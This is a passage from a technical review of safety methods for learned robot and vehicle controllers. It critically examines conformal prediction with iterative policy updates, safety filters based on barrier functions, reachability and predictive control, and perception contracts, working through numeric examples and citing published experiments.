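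Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this circularity by limiting how much each change of plan can affect the pedestrian. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a radius $r_0$ large enough to be safe whatever the car does, and compute a plan with it.
2. Carry out the plan in many encounters and record the prediction errors.
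3. Compute the conformal radius $q_j$ for these errors, using the stronger guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set with high confidence.
4. Enlarge $q_j$ by the most that the errors could grow when the plan changes. This gives the next radius, $r_{j+1}$.
5. Compute a new plan with $r_{j+1}$, and repeat from step 2.

The enlargement in step 4 depends on two Lipschitz constants. The first, $\beta$, limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift when the car's commands change by a given amount. The second, $L$, limits how much the best plan's commands change when the radius changes. Their product $\kappa = \beta L$ is the largest possible shift in her path, in metres, per metre of change in the radius. The new radius must therefore satisfy

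$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

The new radius appears on both sides because the plan depends on it. If $q_j$ is smaller than the old radius and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, a radius of 1 metre would be enough for the measured errors, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The next radius is $(1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2$ metres. The radius has changed by 0.8 metres, so the pedestrian's path can shift by at most $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$ metres. The new radius covers this shift because it is 0.2 metres larger than the 1 metre required for the measured errors.

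#### The smoothness assumptions

Both constants are difficult to justify for real pedestrians. A slight change in the car's speed can change whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits. Her path then shifts by several metres, so no useful $\beta$ exists. The car's best plan can also change abruptly, from passing behind her to passing in front, as the radius shrinks. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a finite $L$ for convex planning problems, in which a point halfway between two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Avoiding a pedestrian is not convex, because a plan halfway between passing on her left and passing on her right would hit her.

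A second version of the method avoids $L$ by computing a plan for each of several radii and measuring how much it differs from the old plan, but it still needs $\beta$. The general formula for $\beta$ gives a value that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For example, if a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 5% per step, it can grow more than elevenfold over 50 steps. Engineers can instead estimate $\beta$ from the steepest change they observe, but this estimate is an upper limit only under further assumptions about the data.

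#### Convergence

The method should ideally settle at a radius $r^*$ for which the resulting plan produces errors that need exactly that radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the distance from $r^*$ by at most

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

apart from an error due to limited calibration data. This factor is below 1 only if $\kappa$ is less than a third. For $\kappa = 0.25$ it is two thirds, so the distance shrinks by at least a third each time. If $\kappa$ is between a third and 1, each update is still safe under the assumptions, but the theorem does not show that the radius settles.

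#### Results for the car and the quadcopters

The first test simulated a car, represented by a point, and a pedestrian who moved away more strongly as the car came closer. The researchers deliberately used a predictor that did not account for this reaction. They ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it, with a target coverage of 90%. The radius settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

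They also tried recalibrating after each change without enlarging the radius, but coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Coverage was also near zero with a radius of about 0.54 that was calibrated once and never properly adjusted for the pedestrian's reaction. These results are clear evidence that ordinary recalibration can fail badly when people react to the car. They are weaker evidence about collisions, because the simulated pedestrian always reacted by moving away from the car. A pedestrian who sped up to cross in front of it would be a harder test.

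In the second test, one quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator. The starting radius was 8 metres, and the first round of data required only 1.31 metres. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the formula gives $(1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres for the next radius. After five updates the radius was 1.02 metres, and coverage remained above 90%.

A $\kappa$ of 0.6 is well above the limit for guaranteed convergence. The radius probably settled anyway because it was shrinking, and for that case the proof has a smaller factor, $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.75 here. All the methods tested avoided every collision, including those without the enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an overcautious radius, but not that the enlargement prevents accidents. They calibrated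 each of the five quadcopters separately at 90% and used the largest radius for all of them. This does not guarantee 90% coverage for all five together, although the measured coverage was high enough.

Applying the method to real traffic would require a great many similar encounters for every update. Each plan is also open-loop, so the car does not replan during an encounter. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each update separately, which leaves up to a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set each time. Over 20 updates, those chances could add up to 100%. Engineers who want every update to be safe therefore need higher confidence for each one, which requires more data.

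### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, needs no limit on how strongly pedestrians react. It starts from a safe policy, a rule that gives each action a probability and has an acceptable failure rate. Engineers also have a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. The method mixes the two by limiting how much more likely an action can become:

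$$\pi_\beta(a) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a limit that the engineers can adjust, unrelated to the pedestrian's sensitivity above. A very small $\beta$ results in the safe policy, and a very large one results in the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy waits for a pedestrian in 90% of encounters and passes her in 10%, while the new policy passes in 80%. With $\beta = 1.5$, passing gets a weight of $\min(0.8, 0.15) = 0.15$ and waiting gets $\min(0.2, 1.35) = 0.2$. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of 43% and 57%. If 4% of passes and 0.5% of waits lead to a near miss, the mixed policy has a near miss in 2% of encounters.

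The engineers can estimate this figure before using the mixed policy. As in weighted conformal prediction, they weight each encounter recorded under the safe policy. The weight is the action's probability under the mixed policy divided by its probability under the safe policy, which is about 4.3 for passing and 0.63 for waiting. The method starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it until the weighted failure rate, with an allowance for limited data, reaches the chosen limit. With a limit of 2% and plentiful data, it stops at a $\beta$ near 1.5.

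The records already contain the pedestrians' reactions to each action, so nobody has to model them. However, the safe policy must have some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take. A car that always waits provides no data about passing, so the safe policy would have to try the riskier manoeuvre at random in real traffic. Long encounters are also a problem, because the weights of the individual decisions are multiplied together. If a car makes 20 decisions and each is twice as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, the weight of that encounter is about a million, and a few such encounters largely determine the estimate.

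The guarantee covers the average failure rate, not any particular encounter. It includes an extra term that grows with how much replacing one calibration example can change $\beta$. The exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. They tested policy control on choosing training data and designing sequences that imitate biological molecules, where a failure wastes a trial but harms nobody. In the sequence task, policy control kept the rate of unusable proposals close to the chosen limits, while the rate without it rose above 80%.

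### Planning with a model learned from images

The car's planner has equations for how the car moves, but there are no simple equations for how a rope moves when a robot handles it. Researchers can instead train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a model with tubes and conformal prediction.

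In the constrained tasks, one network compresses each camera image into 5 or 12 numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's command. The researchers measure this network's errors, calculate a conformal bound from them, and use the bound to build a tube of latent states around each plan. A classifier scores whether a latent state breaks a safety rule. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube passes the classifier and stays within the region covered by the calibration data.

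The theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube over the planning horizon with a chosen probability. The latent state consists of numbers produced by the first network, not the positions of objects, so whether a tube is physically safe depends on the classifier. A separate conformal guarantee covers the classifier, which recognises a new image of a violation with a chosen probability, provided that the image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. But a planner searches for efficient plans rather than picking states at random, and some of the most efficient plans may go through states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

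The tube guarantee also assumes that prediction errors under the planner are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues calibrated on the same kind of expert runs that they used for training, but their planner may behave differently from the experts. If the calibration data include training examples, the measured errors will be too small. The tubes also rely on a linear approximation of the network around the plan, and the conformal bound does not include the approximation error.

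Simulation tests of the planner used 35 random starts and goals per task. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of angles, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The tests compared the planner with one that had the same constraints but no tubes, and with one that had no safety constraints.

| Task | Planner | Safe | Reached goal | Both |
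|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | With tubes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm | Constraints without tubes | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Arm | No safety constraints | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | With tubes | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Cube | Constraints without tubes | 31% | 86% | 28% |
| Cube | No safety constraints | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Rope | With tubes | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Rope | Constraints without tubes | 69% | 92% | 61% |
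| Rope | No safety constraints | 54% | 100% | 54% |

The cube results are strong evidence that tubes help, since the planner without them broke the height limit in most runs. The 100% figures are less conclusive, because 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%. For the rope, Nath and colleagues also calibrated with a permitted miss rate of 40%. Even if that rate applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube, so it does not explain the perfect safety record.

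Each rope plan covered 10 steps, or half a second at the 20 steps per second of the training data, and took 0.65 seconds to compute. This delay is workable in simulation, which can be paused while the planner runs, but not with a real falling object. The tubes added less than a tenth to the computing time. The researchers also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but used the planner without tubes or safety constraints.

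### What the margin costs

A larger margin usually makes the system slower or less direct, but replanning can recover part of this loss. In the simulation with three pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues compared their method, which replans, with an open-loop planner that used only the regions predicted at the start. A penalty based on squared speed, which also reflects the distance travelled, averaged 414 for the open-loop planner and 367 with replanning, 11% less. Their method was still more cautious than the 95% target required, because splitting the failure probability over the steps enlarged the regions.

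For the quadcopter, the reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 as the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. The final radius was still nine times the distance at which the simulator counts a collision. In the pedestrian simulation, the methods with a radius of 0.54 had a lower planning cost than the method whose radius settled at 0.78, but they lacked valid coverage. At least part of the difference in planning cost was therefore due to protection that the smaller radius did not provide.

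Safety constraints do not always reduce performance. The cube planner succeeded more often with tubes (97% against 83%), although the rope planner reached its goal in 89% of runs with tubes and in all runs without safety constraints. Prinster and colleagues found that moderate limits on unusable sequences slightly improved the final designs, probably because fewer trials were wasted. But those limits permitted failure rates above 60%, so the result has little relevance to a car.

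The experiments with vehicles and robots permitted failure rates of 5% to 40%. A car that meets pedestrians every day needs a far lower rate, and therefore larger margins. If engineers permitted one failure in a million trips of 20 steps and split that allowance evenly over the steps, they would need about 20 million calibration trajectories, instead of 2,000, to get a finite radius.

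## Safety filters that correct unsafe actions

Many learned controllers are networks that turn sensor readings directly into commands, so they contain no planning step to which engineers could add a margin. Engineers can leave such a controller unchanged and check its commands before they reach the motors. A safety filter does this many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
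2. The filter uses an explicit model to calculate where the command would take the plant.
3. If the plant would stay in a safe set, the filter passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the plant in the safe set.

If $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed command, the filter solves

$$\min_u\; \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the plant in the safe set.}$$

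The safe set must exclude both accidents and states from which an accident is unavoidable. A car 5 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 50 km/h has not crashed yet, but no command can stop it in time. Every state in the set must therefore allow at least one command that keeps the plant in the set. Engineers find such sets with control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or predictive filters.

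### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this number may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall $h$ metres away. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter limits its approach speed to $h$ metres per second, which is 3 m/s at 3 metres and 1 m/s at 1 metre. At 3 metres, the filter leaves a network command of 2 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 4 m/s to 3 m/s. A robot that starts 3 metres away and always drives at the limit is 1.1 metres from the wall after one second and 0.4 metres after two, and it never reaches the wall.

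Now suppose the robot's real speed can differ from the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s. The filter lowers the limit on the commanded speed to $h - 0.5$, so at 3 metres it allows up to 2.5 m/s. At 0.5 metres it allows no approach, and closer than that, it commands the robot to back away. In the worst case the robot approaches 0.5 m/s faster than commanded, which brings its real speed to $h$, so it still never reaches the wall. If its real speed matches the commanded speed, it stops half a metre short.

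Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the general condition as

$$\nabla h \cdot \hat{f}(x,u) + \gamma h \ge \|\nabla h\|\, r,$$

where $\nabla h$ describes how $h$ changes with the state, $\hat{f}$ is the motion that the model predicts and $r$ is the bound on the model's error. If the command enters the model linearly, finding the nearest command that meets this condition is a small optimisation problem, which a computer can solve a hundred times a second.

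A learned residual can make the filter less cautious. If a network predicts that the robot will approach faster than commanded by $\hat{d}$, with an error of at most $b$, the limit is

$$h - \hat{d} - b.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 m/s. On a level floor, where the network predicts no extra speed, the robot may drive at up to 2.9 m/s when it is 3 metres from the wall, instead of 2.5 m/s. On a slope that adds 0.4 m/s towards the wall, the limit is still 2.5 m/s.

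### Wrong error bounds and weak brakes

If the real speed error is 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 and always points towards the wall, the robot's distance $h$ from the wall changes at $-(h-0.5)-0.8 = -h-0.3$. Starting at 3 metres, the robot hits the wall after 2.4 seconds, at 0.3 m/s. A short violation of the bound far from the wall does little harm, since an extra 0.3 m/s for a tenth of a second brings the robot only 3 cm closer.

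A safety filter can invalidate an error bound measured from data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove this with an example in which the model has the robot's direction of travel reversed. The robot starts within 1 metre of a wall, and the engineers calibrate with a controller that always sends a command of −0.3. According to the model, this command moves the robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, but it actually moves the robot away, so every run is safe. The model's speed error stays below 1.34 m/s in 90% of the runs. Using this value as its margin, the filter calculates that the robot must retreat and sends commands between 0.84 and 1.34, which drive it into the wall in every run. The model's error grows with the size of the command, so it also exceeds 1.34 m/s every time.

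Few engineers would overlook a reversed motor, but model errors often grow with the size of the command, and a filter sends commands that the calibration runs may not contain. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate after every change and enlarge the margin, as the same group did for pedestrians who react to a car.

The method was tested in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. A margin calibrated only once covered the model's error in 66.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating without the enlargement covered it in 87.2%, and the full method in 99.8%. But the robot stayed safe in every run with all three methods. The filter assumes that the whole error points towards the obstacle, which is rarely true, so the robot can often stay safe even when the error exceeds the bound. The experiment is good evidence that the method keeps the bound valid, but it doesn't show that this prevents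 collisions.

The wall example also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot travelling at the 3 m/s limit 3 metres from the wall must brake at 3 m/s² to stay within the limit. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 4.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at 1.7 m/s, even though the filter commands the right speed throughout. A larger $\gamma$ makes this worse because it lets the robot approach faster and brake later. Engineers fix this by including speed in the state and adding a condition on acceleration, which gives a high-order barrier function.

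Sometimes no command meets all the conditions. Suppose the robot is between two walls 0.8 metres apart, and its speed error is still up to 0.5 m/s. At the midpoint, it is 0.4 metres from each wall, so the filter would have to command it to back away from both at once. The optimisation has no solution, and the guarantee no longer applies. A function counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state, some allowed command meets the condition, and showing this can be the hardest part of the design.

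### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes the limits of the brakes and motors into account from the start. It gives each state $x$ the value

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{commands}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \text{distance to the nearest obstacle at time } t.$$

This is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the controller does the best it can from now on. For a robot at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ towards it and maximum deceleration $a$, the value is

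$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $a = 1$ metre per second squared, a robot at 3 metres has a value of 1 metre if it is moving at 2 m/s, and −1.5 metres if it is moving at 3 m/s. A negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. All states with a value of at least zero form the largest possible safe set, so a filter based on exact values can wait until the last moment to override the learned controller. A version of the calculation that allows for disturbances assumes the worst possible disturbance at every moment.

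Few systems have such a simple formula. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid and calculates a value for every point. With 100 grid points per variable, a system described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, while a drone with 12 state variables would need $10^{24}$. The values also depend on where the obstacles are. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that repeating the calculation for every new environment a robot observes would take too much computation.

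Derajić instead trains networks offline on calculated values. Each value is the distance minus a correction that is never negative. In the robot example, this correction is the braking distance. The networks learn only the correction, so the filter can never treat a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, however wrong the network is. It can still misjudge states that lead to an obstacle. If a car needs 16 metres to stop but the network outputs a correction of 12 metres, the car gets a value of 2 metres when it is 14 metres from a wall, although it can't stop in time.

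In simulations and in experiments with real ground and flying robots, this approach avoided collisions better than methods based on distances alone or on hand-designed barriers. Another method replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands and produces candidate barriers for systems with up to 13 state variables. They are only candidates because nobody has proved that a safe command always exists.

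#### Adapting the threshold

A filter that uses a learned value function intervenes when the predicted safety value of a proposed action falls below a threshold. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust this threshold while the system runs. After each step, their filter compares the safety value it predicted for the action with a value calculated from the next observation. If recent predictions were too optimistic, adaptive conformal prediction raises the threshold. When the filter intervenes, it switches to a learned policy trained to maximise the safety value, instead of looking for the safe action closest to the proposed one.

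They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. These are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Steps with an unsafe value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 50% errors permitted | 54 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, 10% errors permitted | 20 | 0.8 |

The adaptive threshold resulted in one-seventh as many unsafe steps as a fixed threshold, and used the safe policy only slightly more often. It also helped in a simpler simulation of a car with random disturbances to its speed and steering. With both disturbances, it reduced unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, compared with 17.8 without a filter.

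But a step counts as unsafe here when the learned value function gives a low value, not when the car collides. The filter is therefore evaluated with the same function it relies on. If that function wrongly gives a high value to a state just in front of an obstacle, the step counts as safe. Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft. It limits the long-run share of steps on which the learned controller's actions lead to a low value, but doesn't certify that the safe policy is safe. The filters also made the car much worse at its task. Even with the fixed threshold, it reached 80% fewer goals.

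### Predictive filters

A predictive filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed command, or one close to it, and ends in a set of states where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the robot, these can be the states in which it stands still. The filter does not need a value for every state.

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the wall, can brake at 1 m/s² and chooses a speed every half second. The network proposes 2.4 m/s. After half a second at this speed, the robot would have 1.8 metres left and need 2.9 to stop, so the filter replaces the proposal with 2 m/s. This is the highest safe speed, because after half a second the robot would have 2 metres left and need exactly 2 to stop.

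The filter also stores the braking plan. If it cannot find a new plan half a second later, the robot follows the stored one and stops. To allow for the model's errors, the filter accepts a plan only if every state the robot could reach under it is safe, as a tube-based planner does. If the filter finds a plan at the first step and the errors stay within their bounds, the robot always has a safe plan to follow.

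#### Neural ensembles as the model

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, replace the explicit model with an ensemble of five networks. Their filter, UPSi, protects a system while a controller learns by trial and error. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise. The filter accepts only plans for which

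$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance between the networks}}$$

exceeds a threshold, on average over the state variables. With a threshold of 0.9, the disagreement between the networks may be at most a ninth of the noise. This stops the planner from choosing actions that look safe only because the networks know little about them.

The proof assumes that the average prediction has negligible bias wherever the networks agree, which is a strong assumption for networks trained on the same data. The proof also requires several smoothness constants. In a test where these were known, the predicted sets contained all 100,000 simulated movements of a cart balancing a pole.

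In the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simpler calculation without the constants, which they acknowledge gives up the formal guarantee. For a simulated drone, they sized the predicted sets to contain only 40% of the predicted outcomes. UPSi still led to substantially fewer violations than XMPSC, an earlier filter that also used neural ensembles but did not check for disagreement. On the cart and pole, UPSi failed to find a plan on 0.75% of time steps, compared with 7.15% for XMPSC. On the drone, the rates were closer, at 0.42% for UPSi and 0.65% for XMPSC.

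When UPSi finds no plan, it follows the previous one. If that plan runs out, UPSi passes on the learned controller's command unchecked. A real vehicle would need a safer fallback. UPSi is also far too slow for a drone in flight. Each optimisation took 10 to 26 seconds for the drone, compared with 0.04 to 0.1 seconds for a pendulum.

### Computing cost and guarantees

| Construction | Prepared in advance | Calculated at each step | Main difficulty |
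|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function that leaves a safe command in every state | One command | Finding the function for a complex system |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A value for every state | A lookup and sometimes a replacement command | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Predictive filter | A set where a simple controller stays safe | A whole plan | Finishing the calculation in time |

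If the model and error bound are valid, all three methods guarantee that a plant starting in the safe set stays there. Barrier functions take little computation but often make the safe set smaller than necessary. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, predictive filters usually work better for systems with many state variables, but their drone results show that planning can still take a lot of computation.

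Engineers can also combine the constructions. Derajić uses learned reachability values both as barrier functions and to define the set in which a short plan must end. Without this requirement, a short plan may end in a state from which the robot can no longer avoid an obstacle.

### Neural Barriers in simulation and in flight

Mirzaeedodangeh et al., Frauenknecht et al. and Huriot et al. tested their filters only in simulation. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) reports tests both in simulation and on a real drone. Its filter learns the residual during flight and needs no earlier training data. It retrains a small network about twice a second, updates a conformal bound on the network's error ten times a second, and calculates a safe command a hundred times a second. The bound gives recent errors more weight so that it can follow changes in the wind.

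In simulation, a robot had to follow a circle of radius 2 metres with the same centre as an obstacle of radius 3 metres. The intended path lay entirely inside the obstacle, so the filter had to keep intervening. A changing force pulled the robot inwards at some times and pushed it outwards at others.

Over ten trials, Neural Barriers never let the robot enter the obstacle. Conventional adaptive filters, which estimate a few parameters of the residual, let the robot spend 43% to 47% of the time inside. A robust filter, which allows for the largest residual seen so far without predicting it, was also safe but kept the robot an average of 1.6 metres from the obstacle. Neural Barriers reduced this distance to 0.36 metres, or 0.16 metres with a network trained in advance.

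The stated guarantee does not explain this safety record. Pan and colleagues chose a coverage of 60% because a higher level made the filter too cautious at the start. At a hundred steps a second, such a bound fails about 40 times a second. The robot probably stayed safe because most of these failures were small or pointed away from the obstacle. The bound also relied on an approximate measurement of the residual. With a stricter bound derived from smoothness assumptions, the average distance rose to 2.6 metres, so in this test the robust filter was less cautious than the version of Neural Barriers with the stronger proof.

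The real drone weighed 38 grams and flew a figure of eight in front of three fans that produced a wind of 27 km/h. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles. The target coverage was 90%, and these are averages over five trials:

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Conventional adaptive filters | 53% | 6 cm |
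| Neural Barriers, first training after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |
| Neural Barriers, trained in advance | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| Neural Barriers, trained in advance and refined | 1.38% | 12 cm |

The learned filters let the drone fly closer to its intended path than the robust filter did, but broke the distance limit 6 to 24 times as much. On average, the version that started learning after 4 seconds came about 12 cm too close at its worst moment. The conventional adaptive filters came only 6 to 7 cm too close, but spent far more time inside the limit. Collecting another 16 seconds of data before the first training reduced the learned filter's worst violation to less than a centimetre.

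These are good results for a network that learns in gusty air, and violations about 1% of the time are compatible with a 90% target. The robust filter would still be the better choice for a drone near people, although the drone would take a longer route.

### Whether a filter makes any learned controller safe

Engineers sometimes present a filter as a way to make any learned controller safe. This is nearly true in the example of the robot and the wall, given a worst-case error bound. The filter keeps the robot from hitting the wall even if the network commands full speed at every step, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

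An error bound measured from data may no longer hold after the network is replaced, because a new network, like the filter, changes the robot's states and commands. Developers need to recalibrate the bound or show that it still holds. Even a worst-case guarantee can fail if a heavy load weakens the robot's braking.

The safe set also has to exist and be large enough to be useful. On a motorway, a car cannot always avoid a driver who suddenly swerves into it, so engineers must assume limits on what other drivers do. A filter cannot make a poor controller good at its task. In the drone simulations, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the trained controller's commands. The changes were small enough for the drone to do its task, but the car with the image-based filter reached few goals.

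Finally, the filter needs to know the plant's state. Suppose that the robot estimates its distance from the wall with a camera, and the estimate can be 0.6 metres too large. When the robot is really 0.3 metres away, the filter may receive a distance of 0.9 metres and allow an approach at 0.4 m/s. To allow for both errors, it has to limit the speed to

$$\hat{h} - 0.6 - 0.5,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the estimated distance. At an estimated 3 metres, the robot may then do 1.9 m/s, and it stops approaching at 1.1 metres. If fog can make the estimate 3 metres too large, it must stop at 3.5 metres.

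Pan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by tracking the drone with motion-capture cameras in the room. A car on a public road has to rely on its own sensors. If its filter gets the distance to a wall from a network that fails to detect the wall, the filter will let through a command to drive into it.

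## Specifying how wrong a perception network may be

To verify a network, engineers need a specification of which outputs are correct for which inputs. They could write one for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are the positions and movements of two aircraft. For a network that estimates a car's position from a camera image, they would need an equation relating each position to the images the camera can take there. Nobody has such an equation, because the image also depends on the light, the weather, the wear on the lane markings and everything else in view.

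In special cases, engineers can find a substitute, such as the image-generating network in the taxiway proofs. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) use camera geometry to derive a mathematical relation between an aircraft's position and what the camera records. They had also used camera geometry in an earlier system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *Refining Perception Contracts* that the earlier system provides strong guarantees, but that the approach takes expertise and has to be tailored to each application.

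### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group leaves the images out of the proof. Its perception contracts state, for each true state of the vehicle, which estimates are good enough to keep it safe. Engineers build and use a contract in three steps:

1. Prove that the controller is safe if it always receives the true state. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.
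2. For each true state, find the estimates that still preserve the invariant when the controller acts on them.
3. Take images at known positions and test whether the network's estimates are among those found in step 2.

Let $p$ be a car's distance in metres to the left of the lane's centre, and $\hat{p}$ the network's estimate of it. At each step, the controller moves the car sideways by half the estimated distance, so the next position is $p - 0.5\hat{p}$. The invariant is that the car stays within 1 metre of the centre. With perfect perception the distance halves at every step, so the controller is safe. With an estimate, the car stays within the limit if $p - 0.5\hat{p}$ is between −1 and 1, which means

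$$2p - 2 \le \hat{p} \le 2p + 2.$$

In the middle of the lane, the estimate may be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. At the left edge, where $p = 1$, it may be at most 1 metre too far to the right, because a larger error would make the car steer out of the lane. It may be up to 3 metres too far to the left, because that error only makes the car steer back harder. A single error bound for all positions would have to be 1 metre, and would reject many harmless estimates.

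*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the whole system is safe if the network obeys the contract in every state the system can reach and the explicit model includes everything the real vehicle and its surroundings can do.

### Lane keeping and crop rows

Astorga and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of an electric car in a 4-metre lane and a farm robot driving between crop rows 76 cm apart. For the car, they combined its distance $d$ from the centre in metres and its heading error $\psi$ in radians into one number, $V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$, and required that $V$ never increase.

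This invariant was too strict near the centre. If the car is 2 cm to the right of the centre and the network places it 2 cm to the left, the controller steers further right and $V$ increases, although the car is in no danger. The researchers therefore relaxed the condition to

$$V_{\text{next}} \le \max(V, 1).$$

The car may now drift up to about a metre from the centre of the lane, but it still can't reach the edge, at 2 metres.

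They rendered 24,144 images from random positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre, with headings up to 15 degrees off, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They then divided the positions and headings into 40 regions. Every estimate preserved the relaxed invariant in 30 of the regions, but some estimates did not in the other ten. The network often failed when the car was at the edge of the road and facing outwards, and the controller then drove it off the road.

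For each region, a program learned a decision tree that separates good estimates from bad ones. A solver then searched for an estimate that passed the tree's tests but would break the invariant. If it found one, the program added it to the bad examples and learned a new tree, and this repeated until the solver found no more. The method produced contracts for all 40 of the car's regions, with its speed anywhere between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, and for all 25 of the farm robot's regions, with 7,733 images. When the trees could use only the differences between true and estimated values, it succeeded in 36 of the car's regions and 18 of the robot's. This supports the idea that the tolerable error depends on where the vehicle is.

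The resulting contracts are precise but hard to guess. One applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing 6 to 9 degrees towards it. If the distance error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the contract requires only that the heading error be below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). A different condition applies if the sum is at least 0.163 but below 0.415, and no estimate is acceptable if it is 0.415 or more.

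The researchers tested the contracts on new images from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. For every image, they checked whether the contract classified the network's estimate correctly. With the relaxed invariant, it did so for 99.9% of images in the 30 good regions and for 80% or 89% in the other ten, depending on which values the trees could use. For the farm robot, the figures were 100% in the good regions and 83% or 99% in the others.

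Since the solver has checked that a contract permits only estimates that preserve the invariant, nearly all the wrong verdicts should be false alarms. (Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that when rounding errors left the solver with only spurious counterexamples, they accepted the contract without a full proof.) These good results for the contracts do not show that the network is safe. In the ten bad regions it still produces estimates that violate the contract, so somebody has to improve the network or keep the car out of those regions.

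A contract can also reveal an error that has not yet caused trouble. In one test, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The car would have preserved the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. Checking the car's movements at low speed would not reveal the error, but the estimate violates the contract because the contract covers the whole range of speeds.

### Lyapunov perception contracts

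A car that stays in its lane is safe, but a landing aircraft also has to get close to the right path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a Lyapunov function, a number $V$ that is small near the target and larger elsewhere. If $V$ always falls while the aircraft is outside the target region, the aircraft must eventually reach that region.

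Suppose an aircraft is $e$ metres above its intended path, and the controller makes it descend at $\hat{e}$ metres per second, where $\hat{e}$ is the estimate of $e$. Then $V = \tfrac12 e^2$ changes at the rate $-e\hat{e}$. If the estimate is always within $r$ metres of the truth, $V$ falls whenever $e$ is greater than $r$, so the aircraft gets closer to the path. An error of up to 3 metres is therefore acceptable if the aircraft must come within 3.6 metres of the path. If snow on the runway raises the error to 5 metres, an aircraft 4 metres too high may receive an estimate of −1 and climb. Engineers can then improve the network or declare that the system must not land in that much snow.

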